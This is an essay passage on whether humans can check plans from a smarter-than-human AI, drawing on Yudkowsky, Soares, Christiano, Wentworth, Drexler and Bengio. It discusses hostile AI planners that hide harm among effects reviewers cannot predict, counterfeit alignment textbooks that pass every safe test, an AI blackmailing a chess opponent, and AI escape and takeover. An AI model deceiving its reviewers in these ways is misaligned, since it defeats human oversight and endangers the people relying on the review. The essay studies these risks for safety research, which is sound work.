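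The step from "not all" to "not enough" can still be sound if the planner is hostile. When nobody is choosing a plan's unpredicted effects, most of them will probably be harmless, as they are when someone builds a fence. But a hostile planner can look for effects its reviewers can't predict and hide harm among them. The reviewers then have to consider the worst effect they could be missing rather than the typical one. So the argument also needs an assumption missing from point 30, that the planner can cause a catastrophe without changing any effect its reviewers can predict. This assumption is false for the detached garage, which cannot bring down the house however the engineer designs it. It is much more plausible for Soares's long string of DNA, which might code for a useful factory or for that factory and something else.

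How much knowledge reviewers need also depends on how confident they are at the start that the planner is trustworthy. Review with a = 0.9 and b = 0.09 raised their confidence from 80% to 97.6%. If they had started at 1%, the same review would have raised it to about 9%, and they would need a to be 99 times b to reach even odds. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could therefore concede that review catches most harmful plans and still refuse to approve anything. But this would be a different argument, which concludes that review helps too little and depends far more on how pessimistic people should be about planners than on whether they can understand plans.

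People who know the essay well disagree about this step. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight researchers at Google's AI laboratory. Point 28, that people cannot foresee all the options a powerful AI system searches, was among the points they agreed with most. Point 30 was among those that divided them most, and one researcher who rejected it argued that verification is easier than generation. Another mostly agreed with point 29, that an output's effects depend on a world people do not fully know, but thought people might be able to judge the consequences of a plan by evaluating the reasoning behind it. That would help only if the reasoning they were shown had actually produced the plan.

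Mowshowitz puts the disputed claim more carefully than point 30 does. He accepts that people can check some outputs, including some they could never have produced. The claim is that no combination of such outputs is enough for a pivotal act, and if it is true, "performing a pivotal act requires trusting the AGI". He finds this highly plausible for every solution proposed so far, but isn't convinced that there are no others. One of the DeepMind researchers suspected that the search for a single decisive act was the mistake, and that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough.

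## What can be predicted about a plan made by a smarter planner?

The dispute over point 30 is partly about how much anyone can predict about an agent smarter than they are. The novelist Vernor Vinge faced this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of the editor John Campbell's reply, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as such a character to work out what the character would do.

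Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this to agents in general, stating that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well as it did by making the same moves. One reader of the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, given an enormous amount of time, but the person would then be playing as well as Deep Blue.

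Predicting most of a smarter planner's moves is easier than predicting all of them, but much less useful. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* examines an accusation of cheating at the 2006 world championship match. In one game, Vladimir Kramnik had matched the program Fritz 9 on 29 of the last 32 moves, and another program on 30. But of those 32 moves, 21 were forced and five were ties between good moves. The remaining six included two clear mistakes, a record no better than chance. Someone who correctly predicted nine in ten steps of a plan might likewise have predicted only the obvious ones.

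Reviewers only have to judge a plan, though, not predict it, because the planner shows it to them. In chess, judging moves is as hard as choosing them, since a player who could judge each of twenty legal moves as well as Deep Blue could match its play by picking the best one. Judging can be easier when there are too many options to go through. For example, a mathematician who can check any proof cannot find new ones by reading every possible text. So Vinge's principle implies that people would not have thought of a superhuman plan, but not that they can't check one.

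Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an AI system "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if people cannot imagine all the options open to it there. The system is strongly uncontainable if people also don't know all the domain's rules, and so might not recognise its solution even after hearing it, just as a medieval reader might not recognise an air conditioner's design as a way to cool a room. Vinge's principle supports the claim that a smarter planner is uncontainable, but the argument about approving plans needs something closer to strong uncontainability.

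### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An observer who cannot predict an agent's moves may still be able to predict their outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn next, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly confident of the result. Deep Blue's opponents were in the same position. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

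Arbital explains where the confidence comes from with an imagined second player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer would write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. An observer with no idea which it will choose could give each of twenty moves 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities, so if the observer thought Deep Blue was 5% likely to make a move, RandomBlue makes it 5% of the time.

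The observer now has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A simplified game shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose every position offers two plausible moves, one good and one a blunder, and the observer cannot tell which is which, so gives each a 50% chance. Deep Blue always finds the good move. RandomBlue picks at random, so it has about one chance in a trillion of getting through forty moves without a blunder. The observer's list gives the probability of each move but not the reason a player would make it, which for Deep Blue is that its search rated the move best.

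For the same reason, how a surprising move should change the observer's forecast depends on which program plays it. Suppose the observer gives a move a 2% probability because it looks terrible, and Deep Blue plays it. Deep Blue's search must have rated the move above every other, including the observer's favourites. The favourites may have been worse than they looked, but a move this unlikely probably beat them all because it was much better than it looked. The observer should now expect to lose more badly. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it was picked by chance and is probably as bad as it looks, so the observer should expect to win sooner.

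None of this would happen to a *logically omniscient* observer, one who knew every logical consequence of everything they knew. Standard probability theory assumes such observers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the assumption with a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. In the standard theory, anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows which chute the ball will come out of. A real person could have the complete drawings and still not know, because tracing the ball's path would take too long.

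A logically omniscient observer who had Deep Blue's program would assign its next move a probability of 100%. RandomBlue, choosing moves according to that observer's probabilities, would play exactly as Deep Blue does. The two players differ only because real observers cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. A reviewer with a complete plan is in much the same position as the person with the drawings.

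### What a strange plan tells its reviewers

Yudkowsky's confidence that his friend will get him to the airport depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city. These are beliefs about the friend's aims and competence, so Yudkowsky is trusting his friend. People under Vingean uncertainty can therefore be confident in a plan they cannot follow, but only for reasons that a reviewer could have had without reading it.

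Some of the essay's readers found the example unremarkable. One wrote that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, but everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds of each bounce would be enough to prove this, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he would win. An observer also has to know that he is trying to win. A thermostat is a closer comparison, because people can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, but only because they know what temperature somebody set.

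Reviewers of a superhuman plan may not know its target. When a step baffles them, they are like spectators who see Deep Blue make an astonishing move without knowing which side it is playing for. The move is good news only if Deep Blue is on their side. It might also be a mistake, as it would be if RandomBlue, which picks moves at random, had made it. Reviewers may be right to conclude that the planner knows something they don't, but they still have no reassurance about what it will use that ability for.

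If trustworthy and untrustworthy planners are equally likely to include a baffling step, the earlier odds calculation implies that reviewers who were 80% confident that the planner was trustworthy should remain 80% confident after reading it. But if the step shows that the planner is more capable than they thought, more depends on their being right, because they should expect a better result from a trustworthy planner and a worse one from a hostile planner.

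Knowing a smarter planner's aim lets reviewers expect that it will achieve that aim, but not predict what else will happen. Somebody watching Deep Blue could expect it to win, but could not say which pieces would be left on the board. Reviewers who knew only that a planner was aiming to destroy every GPU could expect the GPUs to be destroyed, but not that anyone would survive. A passenger whose friend is driving does not worry about this because he assumes that his friend also wants to avoid running people over. So reviewers would need to know both the goal that people gave the planner and what it will avoid while pursuing that goal.

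### Where people can predict more

Vinge's principle does not apply where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent is. This holds only while the opponent is confined to the game. Arbital points out that an opponent who can also bribe or distract the human player has many more options.

People can also firmly predict what a system will do in one domain when they cannot predict what it will do in another. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. This prediction, like the one based on the dishonest customer's bank card limit, does not depend on anyone's aims, because a chess program has no way to reach out.

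People can sometimes work out what parts of a design do without knowing what the whole is for. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They could guess that its pipes are metal to keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Reviewers might similarly recognise that part of a plan generates power or makes money. They would then know something about what the plan could do, but little about its aim, because power and money are useful for almost anything. The aliens also had no reason to disguise their machine, whereas a planner that expected a review might make a dangerous part look ordinary.

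### How an agent could approve a smarter successor

Like a human reviewer, an AI system that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites itself to become smarter, has to decide whether to go ahead without knowing exactly what the new system will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*. It means judging in general terms whether a smarter agent will behave reliably, without predicting its individual actions.

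People already trust planners whose steps they cannot predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city but not the steps they will take on foot, because they trust their future self to work those out. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves against Kasparov, but according to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, knowing how it searched through possible continuations of a game justified their belief that it was trying to win. Reviewers could justify trusting a planner in this way only if they understood its workings as well as the programmers understood Deep Blue's.

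Standard decision theory is a poor tool for studying such reasoning because it assumes logical omniscience. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, if a logically omniscient agent knew that its future actions would be rational, it could also work out exactly what they would be. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed models in which agents use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They did not expect real agents to base all their actions on proofs, but thought proof was the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

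Consider an agent that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, using the same axioms. It cannot list the successor's future actions, so it needs to prove something general, that whatever the successor does will be safe. Because the successor acts only on proofs, the agent has to show, for every claim P that the successor might prove:

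if P is provable, then P is true.

An agent that relies on its own proofs would seem to be committed to this already. But the logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that prevents it from proving any such general statement. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, if an agent can prove that P is true if provable, then it can prove P. Suppose the agent could prove that everything provable from its axioms is true. It could then prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1. Its axioms would be inconsistent, and from inconsistent axioms it could prove that any action was safe. Researchers call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the result as meaning that a proof system can prove its own reliability about a statement only when it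 can already prove the statement.

The obstacle from Löb's theorem applies to blanket approval. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that one way to avoid it is to forbid the second agent from acting and use it only to prove theorems. The first agent can then check each proof as it arrives, without having to vouch for all of them in advance. So the theorem does not prevent people from reviewing plans one at a time, provided each plan comes with a proof that they can check and that covers the effects they care about.

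An agent could instead trust its successors without a reason, but this leads to a different failure. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it leaves the button alone because it trusts tomorrow's version to press it. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

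### Trust without proof

People rarely need proof before they trust somebody, and it is unclear how far these results apply to agents that settle for high probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that self-trust might be easier for such agents. But Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same obstacles appeared in early probabilistic logics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found the problem posed by Löb's theorem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief once agents could reason about themselves, and offered two alternatives that avoid it.

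In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some results about when an agent trusts its later self, meaning that it would not prefer to modify that self if given the chance. In their main result, the agent does not know what it will choose later, only that it will choose whatever its decision rule rates highest. Under several further assumptions, it has no reason to interfere. One is that the agent can estimate the value of the later choice as well as if it knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that the assumption comes close to violating Vinge's principle.

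Even without that weakness, the result would be of limited use to a human reviewer. A reviewer who doubts a planner's aims has to determine what the planner wants, but the agent doesn't have to do this for its later self, because both judge success by the same standard.

Recent work on language models has mostly stopped seeking a guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust in a successor for a limited period instead of full certification. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how goals and safeguards would persist through many successive revisions to the process that improves the models.

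Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that if an automatic reviewer must always reach a decision about a proposed update to an AI system, it cannot accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They construct an update that runs the reviewer's own program to get its verdict. The update then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. The same limit applies to a reviewer that makes some decisions at random, with a limited chance of error.

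The theorem shows that no reviewer can reject every bad update and still accept every improvement. Safe review remains possible, since a reviewer that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. The construction also requires an exact copy of the reviewer, and no planner has an exact copy of a human being. Moser and colleagues show that an automatic reviewer can avoid the problem if it considers a fixed number of proposals and judges each by a test of limited length. But they also construct a series of updates in which the test score rises each time while true performance falls. A long programme of AI research could go wrong in the same way, with every result passing its test but making matters worse.

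## Must a plan strong enough to end the danger from AI be too complex to check?

Vinge's principle allows for plans that people could never have found but could still check. The argument's first premise is that no such plan would be strong enough to end the acute risk period. Much of the support for this premise comes from what *AGI Ruin* says about a "pivotal weak act". This would be something that people cannot do today, that an AI system could do while still too weak to be dangerous, and that would stop every other developer from destroying the world a year later. MIRI holds that no such act exists. Stopping other developers of roughly equal ability takes a great deal of power, because they don't want to be stopped. Anyone who can't do it now needs a system that can work out things they were nowhere near working out themselves. The essay's example of a weak act is having GPT-4 post scientifically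 literate arguments on Twitter, which might improve public debate but would not stop a rival laboratory from building a dangerous system six months later.

Point 30 then calls a humanly checkable output "another form of pivotal weak act which does not exist". This stretches a claim about weak systems to cover outputs that are easy to check, though a strong system can also produce a simple output. People might be able to understand a plan that only a strong system could find. The fact that nobody has named a checkable plan is weak evidence that none exists, because people would not have named one yet if finding it takes a superhuman search.

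*AGI Ruin* itself describes a hypothetical document that would be strong enough to end the danger and simple enough for people to understand. The document is a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. The essay estimates that researchers who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Its example of a simple idea comes from neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a complicated function called a sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and works much better.

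### A string of DNA and a tree of experiments

Soares offered two examples of plans that a reviewer could not verify. The first is an enormous string of bits that an AI system would send to its motors. People decode it and find that it makes long strands of DNA. The DNA supposedly codes for a protein factory, which could help build a general-purpose factory for molecular machines. Soares thought reviewers would be hard-pressed to confirm that the plan does all of this and nothing else.

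Checking that the strands would do nothing else is harder. A laboratory could make them and see whether a protein factory appeared, but success would not rule out a second function that needed different conditions. Similarly, a homeowner can confirm that a house has a front door by walking through it, but would have to inspect every wall to rule out a hidden door.

In the second example, the plan is "less like a story and more like a tree". The AI system proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, and use them to make a protein factory and then a factory for molecular machines. It would keep experimenting until it could build machines for a good pivotal act. Most of the steps do not exist yet when the reviewers decide. A plan with thirty experiments, each with two possible outcomes, could unfold in more than a billion ways. Soares concluded that people who approved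 such a plan would have to trust the system's thinking and its idea of what is good.

That follows only if they approve the whole tree at once. They could instead approve the laboratory and the first experiment, read the results, and then consider the second. This would take thirty decisions, each with two possible results to consider. It would also take time, which a developer racing a rival may not have, and it would not make the most dangerous step easier to understand. Before the factory was switched on, the reviewers would again have to judge a string of DNA. So if they have time to go slowly, the tree makes the plan only a little harder to check than the string alone.

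### Checking what one could not have found

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called MIRI's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also rejected the search for a single decisive act. He argued that aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is, and use up opportunities that a misaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Together these contributions could greatly reduce the risk, even if none were decisive.

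Christiano also doubted that early AI systems would need to understand much that people do not, since they might transform the world mainly by being fast and cheap. A plan from such a system could be very long yet consist of steps that people know how to follow. Point 30, by contrast, assumes that the planner relies on facts its reviewers lack.

When a reader asked for examples from different fields, Christiano offered several. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that general relativity explains the known phenomena is easier than inventing the theory. Customers can judge software by trying it, asking how it works, and having the programmers write good tests. Engineers can test a GPU or a quantum computer by running it. He thought that philosophy papers and alignment ideas were also easier to evaluate than to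 produce, though he acknowledged having less objective evidence there. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

In the clearest of these examples, people check a thing by using it. Christiano found the point completely clear for a finished computer. For a computer's design, he thought it "almost certainly true" but had less experience. Reviewers of a plan have only the design. Even using a thing may not reveal everything that matters about it. A visitor to the website can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

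Several readers objected that nobody in Christiano's examples was trying to deceive anyone. He replied that making hardware that only seems useful is apparently much harder than making useful hardware, and that people could recognise a sound argument exposing the fake more easily than anyone could produce the fake. But someone has to find that argument first. One reader recalled Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe was not trying to fool anyone, yet mathematicians generally accepted his proof for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

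Christiano also accepts that reviewers would miss some harmful actions. He says one known difficulty of alignment is that an AI system could tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people would not recognise the tampering "even if they spent a very long time examining proposed actions". He adds that some bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years. He and MIRI therefore agree that uncheckable plans exist, but disagree about how much can be achieved without them.

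### Defects that buyers never notice

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks Christiano is badly wrong about checking. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a refrigerator and some flip-flops. If he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find a defect he had never noticed that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. In a later discussion, he gave the example of a badly placed screen. People adjust to it without thinking, and when their necks hurt hours later, it takes some investigation to find out why.

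Wentworth expects delegating alignment research to AI to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to. He sees a significant chance that delegating most of the research would work, but he wouldn't usually expect it to.

Readers replied that anybody can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a bottle leaks without being able to make either. One added that when they learn more about popular products, they mostly discover good features they had missed. Wentworth agreed that some properties are easy to check, but argued that these rarely include everything people care about and, for AI, don't even include everything "needed to not die".

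The household examples suggest that hidden defects are common, but most of these defects are nuisances, such as a chair that hurts the buyer's neck. If a chair had a deadly fault, somebody would probably find out, because many people use the same model. Reviewers of a pivotal plan have no record of earlier use to consult. So Wentworth gives good reason to think they would miss some flaws, but weaker reason to think they would miss a catastrophic one.

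Another of his examples is more troubling for Christiano's hope that many small contributions could add up. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company cannot test in advance and that fails if any part is wrong. When the product fails, a worker still cannot tell whether his own part was to blame. Suppose the reviewers of a research programme are so good that only 1% of the results they approve contain a serious flaw. If the programme relies on every one of a hundred approved results, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all hundred are sound is about 37%.

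The risk is much lower if the contributions work separately, because one can fail without disabling the others. Christiano's list includes both separate contributions and ones that build on each other. A public demonstration that misaligned AI is dangerous is useful even if other alignment research turns out to be wrong, whereas an alignment method may depend on a long chain of earlier results.

### Accepting only plans of a checkable kind

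A proposal in the thread under Soares's post falls between these positions. It would have reviewers accept only the kinds of plan that would be hard to fool them about. This would defeat the first premise only if reviewers could judge such plans reliably even when the planner was hostile, and if at least one of those plans was strong enough to end the danger.

Christiano defended a similar view in an exchange with Wentworth about computer programs. No general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But someone who commissions a program that stops can reject any program they are unsure about and ask for a plainer one. The programmer then has to make it obvious that the program stops. Wentworth answered that a hostile programmer would look for programs that only seem plain, and that people would mostly fail to notice when they had been fooled.

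Christiano thought people could still investigate this by looking for tricks that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to spot. He had looked at some entries in a contest for writing deceptive code, and found that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. But the contestants were human, so their entries are weak evidence of what a superhuman planner could hide.

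If anything can be checked, a proved theorem can. Computer scientists had long sought a deterministic algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the smallest total weight, in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of links. An algorithm Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 takes longer than that only by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in linear time. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified the work, simplified it and made it clearer.

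The proof verifies this algorithm for every network, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many. The case also shows that human researchers can check a solution to a problem they had failed to solve for decades. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describes a similar case from the same month, in which Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an algorithm for the related problem of choosing a tree whose busiest link does not carry too much traffic. The researchers replaced some of the algorithm's parts with simpler ones before vouching for the result. Reviewers of a plan can likewise check and use a simpler version instead of the original, if they can find one.

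On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly any of the proofs seemed to have been understood yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving one of the newly proved conjectures, and she told him that the proof felt like something written by a person on psychedelics. Computers had checked some of the proofs, so people could know that these theorems were true before they understood why. One day is also very little time to understand a major proof. The bigger limitation, as Arbital noted, is that no known theorem would end the acute risk period just by being provable.

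A *textbook on alignment* would be far more useful, but only parts of it would be as easy to check. Readers could follow its proofs and repeat its experiments. To test an idea like max(*x*, 0), they could train one network with the new function and one with the old, and compare them. But the textbook would also have to explain how to align systems much more capable than any that existed, and MIRI expects some problems to appear for the first time in such systems. A hostile planner could write a counterfeit textbook whose advice works on every system readers can safely test but fails on the more capable system they need to align.

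People already have trouble judging alignment ideas from other humans. One reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* pointed out that Wentworth and Christiano have both watched the field struggle to reach agreement. The reader who proposed the textbook under Soares's post expected careful study to expose a fake, but still thought the scheme would fail in practice, because an AI system able to write the textbook could probably escape and take over the world. That objection is to running the planner, so it would apply even if the textbook were easy to check.

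A *policy proposal* is the easiest of the candidates to read. Suppose the planner drafts a treaty under which governments limit and monitor the chips used to train AI. Officials and lawyers could understand every clause. They could not foresee how every country would respond, but that is true of any treaty, and governments can amend one that works badly.

Such a treaty might also be strong enough. Yudkowsky himself has since urged humanity to "back off" and enhance human intelligence before it continues with AI. People can understand that plan, and they came up with it without an AI. It does not contradict point 30, which covers only acts that people can't go and do right now, but it shows that people may lack agreement rather than knowledge. Christiano thinks a policy change on the necessary scale would be unusual in history, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of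 humanity's chance of survival. A superhuman planner might help by finding the arguments and concessions that would persuade every government to sign. People could then easily read the treaty but might not understand why every government had signed it.

Treaties and strategies are open-ended work and lack the definite test that a theorem has. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, people will be able to check most of the first superhuman outputs, as they can the algorithm for spanning trees. This would give Christiano's approach time to work. But it would not help people judge a superhuman strategy when one arrived, and by then they might have grown used to outputs with a definite test.

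The first premise looks much stronger for a *novel molecular machine*. In a scenario from *AGI Ruin*, an AI system emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. That person does not know what the mixing is for. Reviewers who had the complete sequences might still not know what the mixture would build.

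Better tools could narrow this gap. In 2012 Yudkowsky used protein folding as an example of something people could not confirm for themselves, and programs such as AlphaFold 2 now predict how proteins fold. But knowing each protein's shape is far from knowing what a machine made of many proteins will do outside the laboratory. Testing a small batch would be unsafe if the machines could copy themselves and one escaped. Burning all the world's GPUs, MIRI's usual example of a pivotal act, would take machines of roughly this sort, which would have to find the chips in what the essay calls "an incredibly complicated open environment". Reviewers could refuse every plan that involves such machines, but if MIRI is right about how much power the task takes, they would be refusing the only plans that could succeed.

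## Does the argument need a planner with goals of its own?

The argument so far has assumed that the planner has aims that might conflict with ours, but a planner might have no aims. A language model in its basic form continues whatever text it receives, so it will draft a plan for a hospital or a bank robbery depending on the prompt.

Eric Drexler built a proposal on this observation in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He objects to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts. He prefers an *open agency*, in which separate systems generate, evaluate and carry out plans. People give a goal as a prompt to several different generative models, which produce many plans. Independent AI critics help people compare the plans, and most are rejected. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while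 monitors report on progress. Drexler has in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which people already divide among planners, managers and auditors.

Any role in this arrangement could go to an arbitrarily capable model, so its safety doesn't come from keeping the parts weak. Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The plans could therefore still be superhuman, and reviewers could fail to understand them.

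He answers this briefly, by requiring that a plan leave the planner in a form other systems can interpret and by letting people reject any plan that comes with a poor explanation. But a machine could also interpret Soares's string of DNA, which reviewers would struggle to verify. A good explanation also has to describe the plan accurately, and Armstrong worried that summaries might not. One reader who defended Drexler's proposal accepted that a plan for surgery by tiny machines might run to terabytes of instructions, and that people would have to leave the checking to other AI systems. The budgets and small steps are more promising because, like the detached garage, they can limit harm even if nobody understands the whole plan.

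### Dangerous plans from a harmless planner

Wentworth agrees with Yudkowsky that a planner without goals of its own could still produce a lethal plan. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the forum user Raemon paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. The list has no goals, and nobody has acted on it. Wentworth expects most of the plans that might work to involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any hard task. He also expects most ways of acquiring them to be bad for people, because a plan to seize resources is fairly simple to specify, while human values are so complicated that few plans would fit them by accident. An honest AI system that only read out the top of the list could therefore give a lethal answer.

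Raemon supposes that an optimistic researcher would inspect the plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. But the researcher might not recognise the unfriendly plans, and would have to read a great many plans before reaching a good one. According to Wentworth, people tend to imagine that if they asked for a hundred plans, about half would be reasonable.

If the planner has no aims, reviewers start the earlier odds calculation from the share of good plans among those its search produces, instead of from their confidence in the planner. Suppose they again pass 90% of good plans and 9% of harmful ones. If half the plans are good, reviewers can be about 91% confident in one that passes. If one in a million is good, they will approve roughly 100,000 harmful plans for every good one. Asking for more plans doesn't improve those odds, and neither does picking at random among the plans that pass.

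Nobody knows what share of successful plans are safe, but Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2023 that it is tiny for very ambitious tasks. He imagined picking a plan at random from all possible written plans that would achieve something like a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expected that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. He reasoned that success at such a task usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also likelier to succeed if it involves gathering resources and removing potential threats, and humans are a potential threat and a source of useful atoms. In Bensinger's view, the danger comes from the task and the thinking it requires, whether or not the planner is an agent.

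Developers do not draw plans at random, so the thought experiment matters only if real planners resemble a random draw. Bensinger thinks they do in the relevant ways, because current methods produce powerful search processes very unlike human minds, even when the training data comes from humans. This step is weaker than the thought experiment, because a model trained on human writing starts from the kinds of plan that people propose, few of which involve killing everyone. The resemblance should grow if developers then train the model heavily on results, since that favours whatever works, including methods no person would have considered.

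### Why a chess program is safe

Richard Ngo answered Raemon's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". Wentworth's reasoning then has exactly the same structure, but its conclusion is plainly false, because chess programs search for winning moves far better than people do without hurting anyone. Ngo listed other tasks, including proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He was willing to suppose that the argument held for taking over the galaxy, but said someone would then have to explain why curing cancer or solving alignment was more like that than like playing chess.

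Some readers answered that chess is isolated from the world. The program considers only legal moves, which its programmers can fully describe in advance. Another reader imagined a search that also covered what to say to the grandmaster. The best opening might be to ask him how his trip to Madrid went, which would tell him that the AI system knew about his affair and might expose him if he won. The system could choose this remark without disliking him, as long as the remark was among its options and it had a good model of how he would react.

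The AI-generated algorithm for spanning trees supports the distinction these readers drew. It was extremely hard to find, but people could use it without acting on any strategy for dealing with the world. A pivotal act has to change what other developers do, so its planner, unlike a chess program, has to take them into account.

Ngo agreed that a highly intelligent, highly agentic system would misbehave on almost any task, but he asked how agentic the *first* system capable of a pivotal task would be. Evolution selected humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for doing abstract science, so he thought AI systems might outdo people at much intellectual work while remaining comparatively bad at taking over. One reader replied that any system able to do a hard enough task could also think of betraying its creators, but admitted that nobody knew where the threshold was.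 The chess example refutes the claim that all powerful search is dangerous, but without knowing that threshold, we can't tell whether a system capable of a pivotal task would be dangerous.

### Dividing up the planner

Soares objected to an earlier version of Drexler's idea, which would split advanced AI into separate services. He expected that either the services would be too limited to matter, or one of them would be intelligent enough to contain the whole alignment problem, "hard parts and all". Drexler replied that he had never assumed the services must have limited intelligence, and argued that collusion between superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers could naturally set up.

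That is a reply to the fear that the parts will conspire. But if Wentworth is right, a lethal plan can be approved without any conspiracy, because every critic can honestly fail to see what is wrong with it. Drexler's division of labour does make the requirement easier to meet, because the generator no longer needs good goals. It has to produce at least one acceptable plan, and some other part has to recognise it. (A related architecture by the researcher known as davidad would rely on formal specifications for this.) Soares's problem then becomes how to build an evaluator that can judge superhuman plans and has no reason to mislead anyone about them.

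### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is trying to build such an evaluator. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning the ways a system can act on the world, and argue that a system needs all three to pose the risks they describe. By their definition, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but it can only move pieces. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would have great intelligence, few affordances and no goals. It would suggest theories that explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that a given statement is true.

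Bengio and colleagues, who are some of the strongest advocates of AI without goals, see a risk in using it as a planner. They write that dangerous subgoals could return "even without a formal reward function" if people ask it for plans of action. Looking for the plans most likely to succeed might work much like maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to achieve safely creates pressure to find loopholes in the safety rules. This is close to Wentworth's view.

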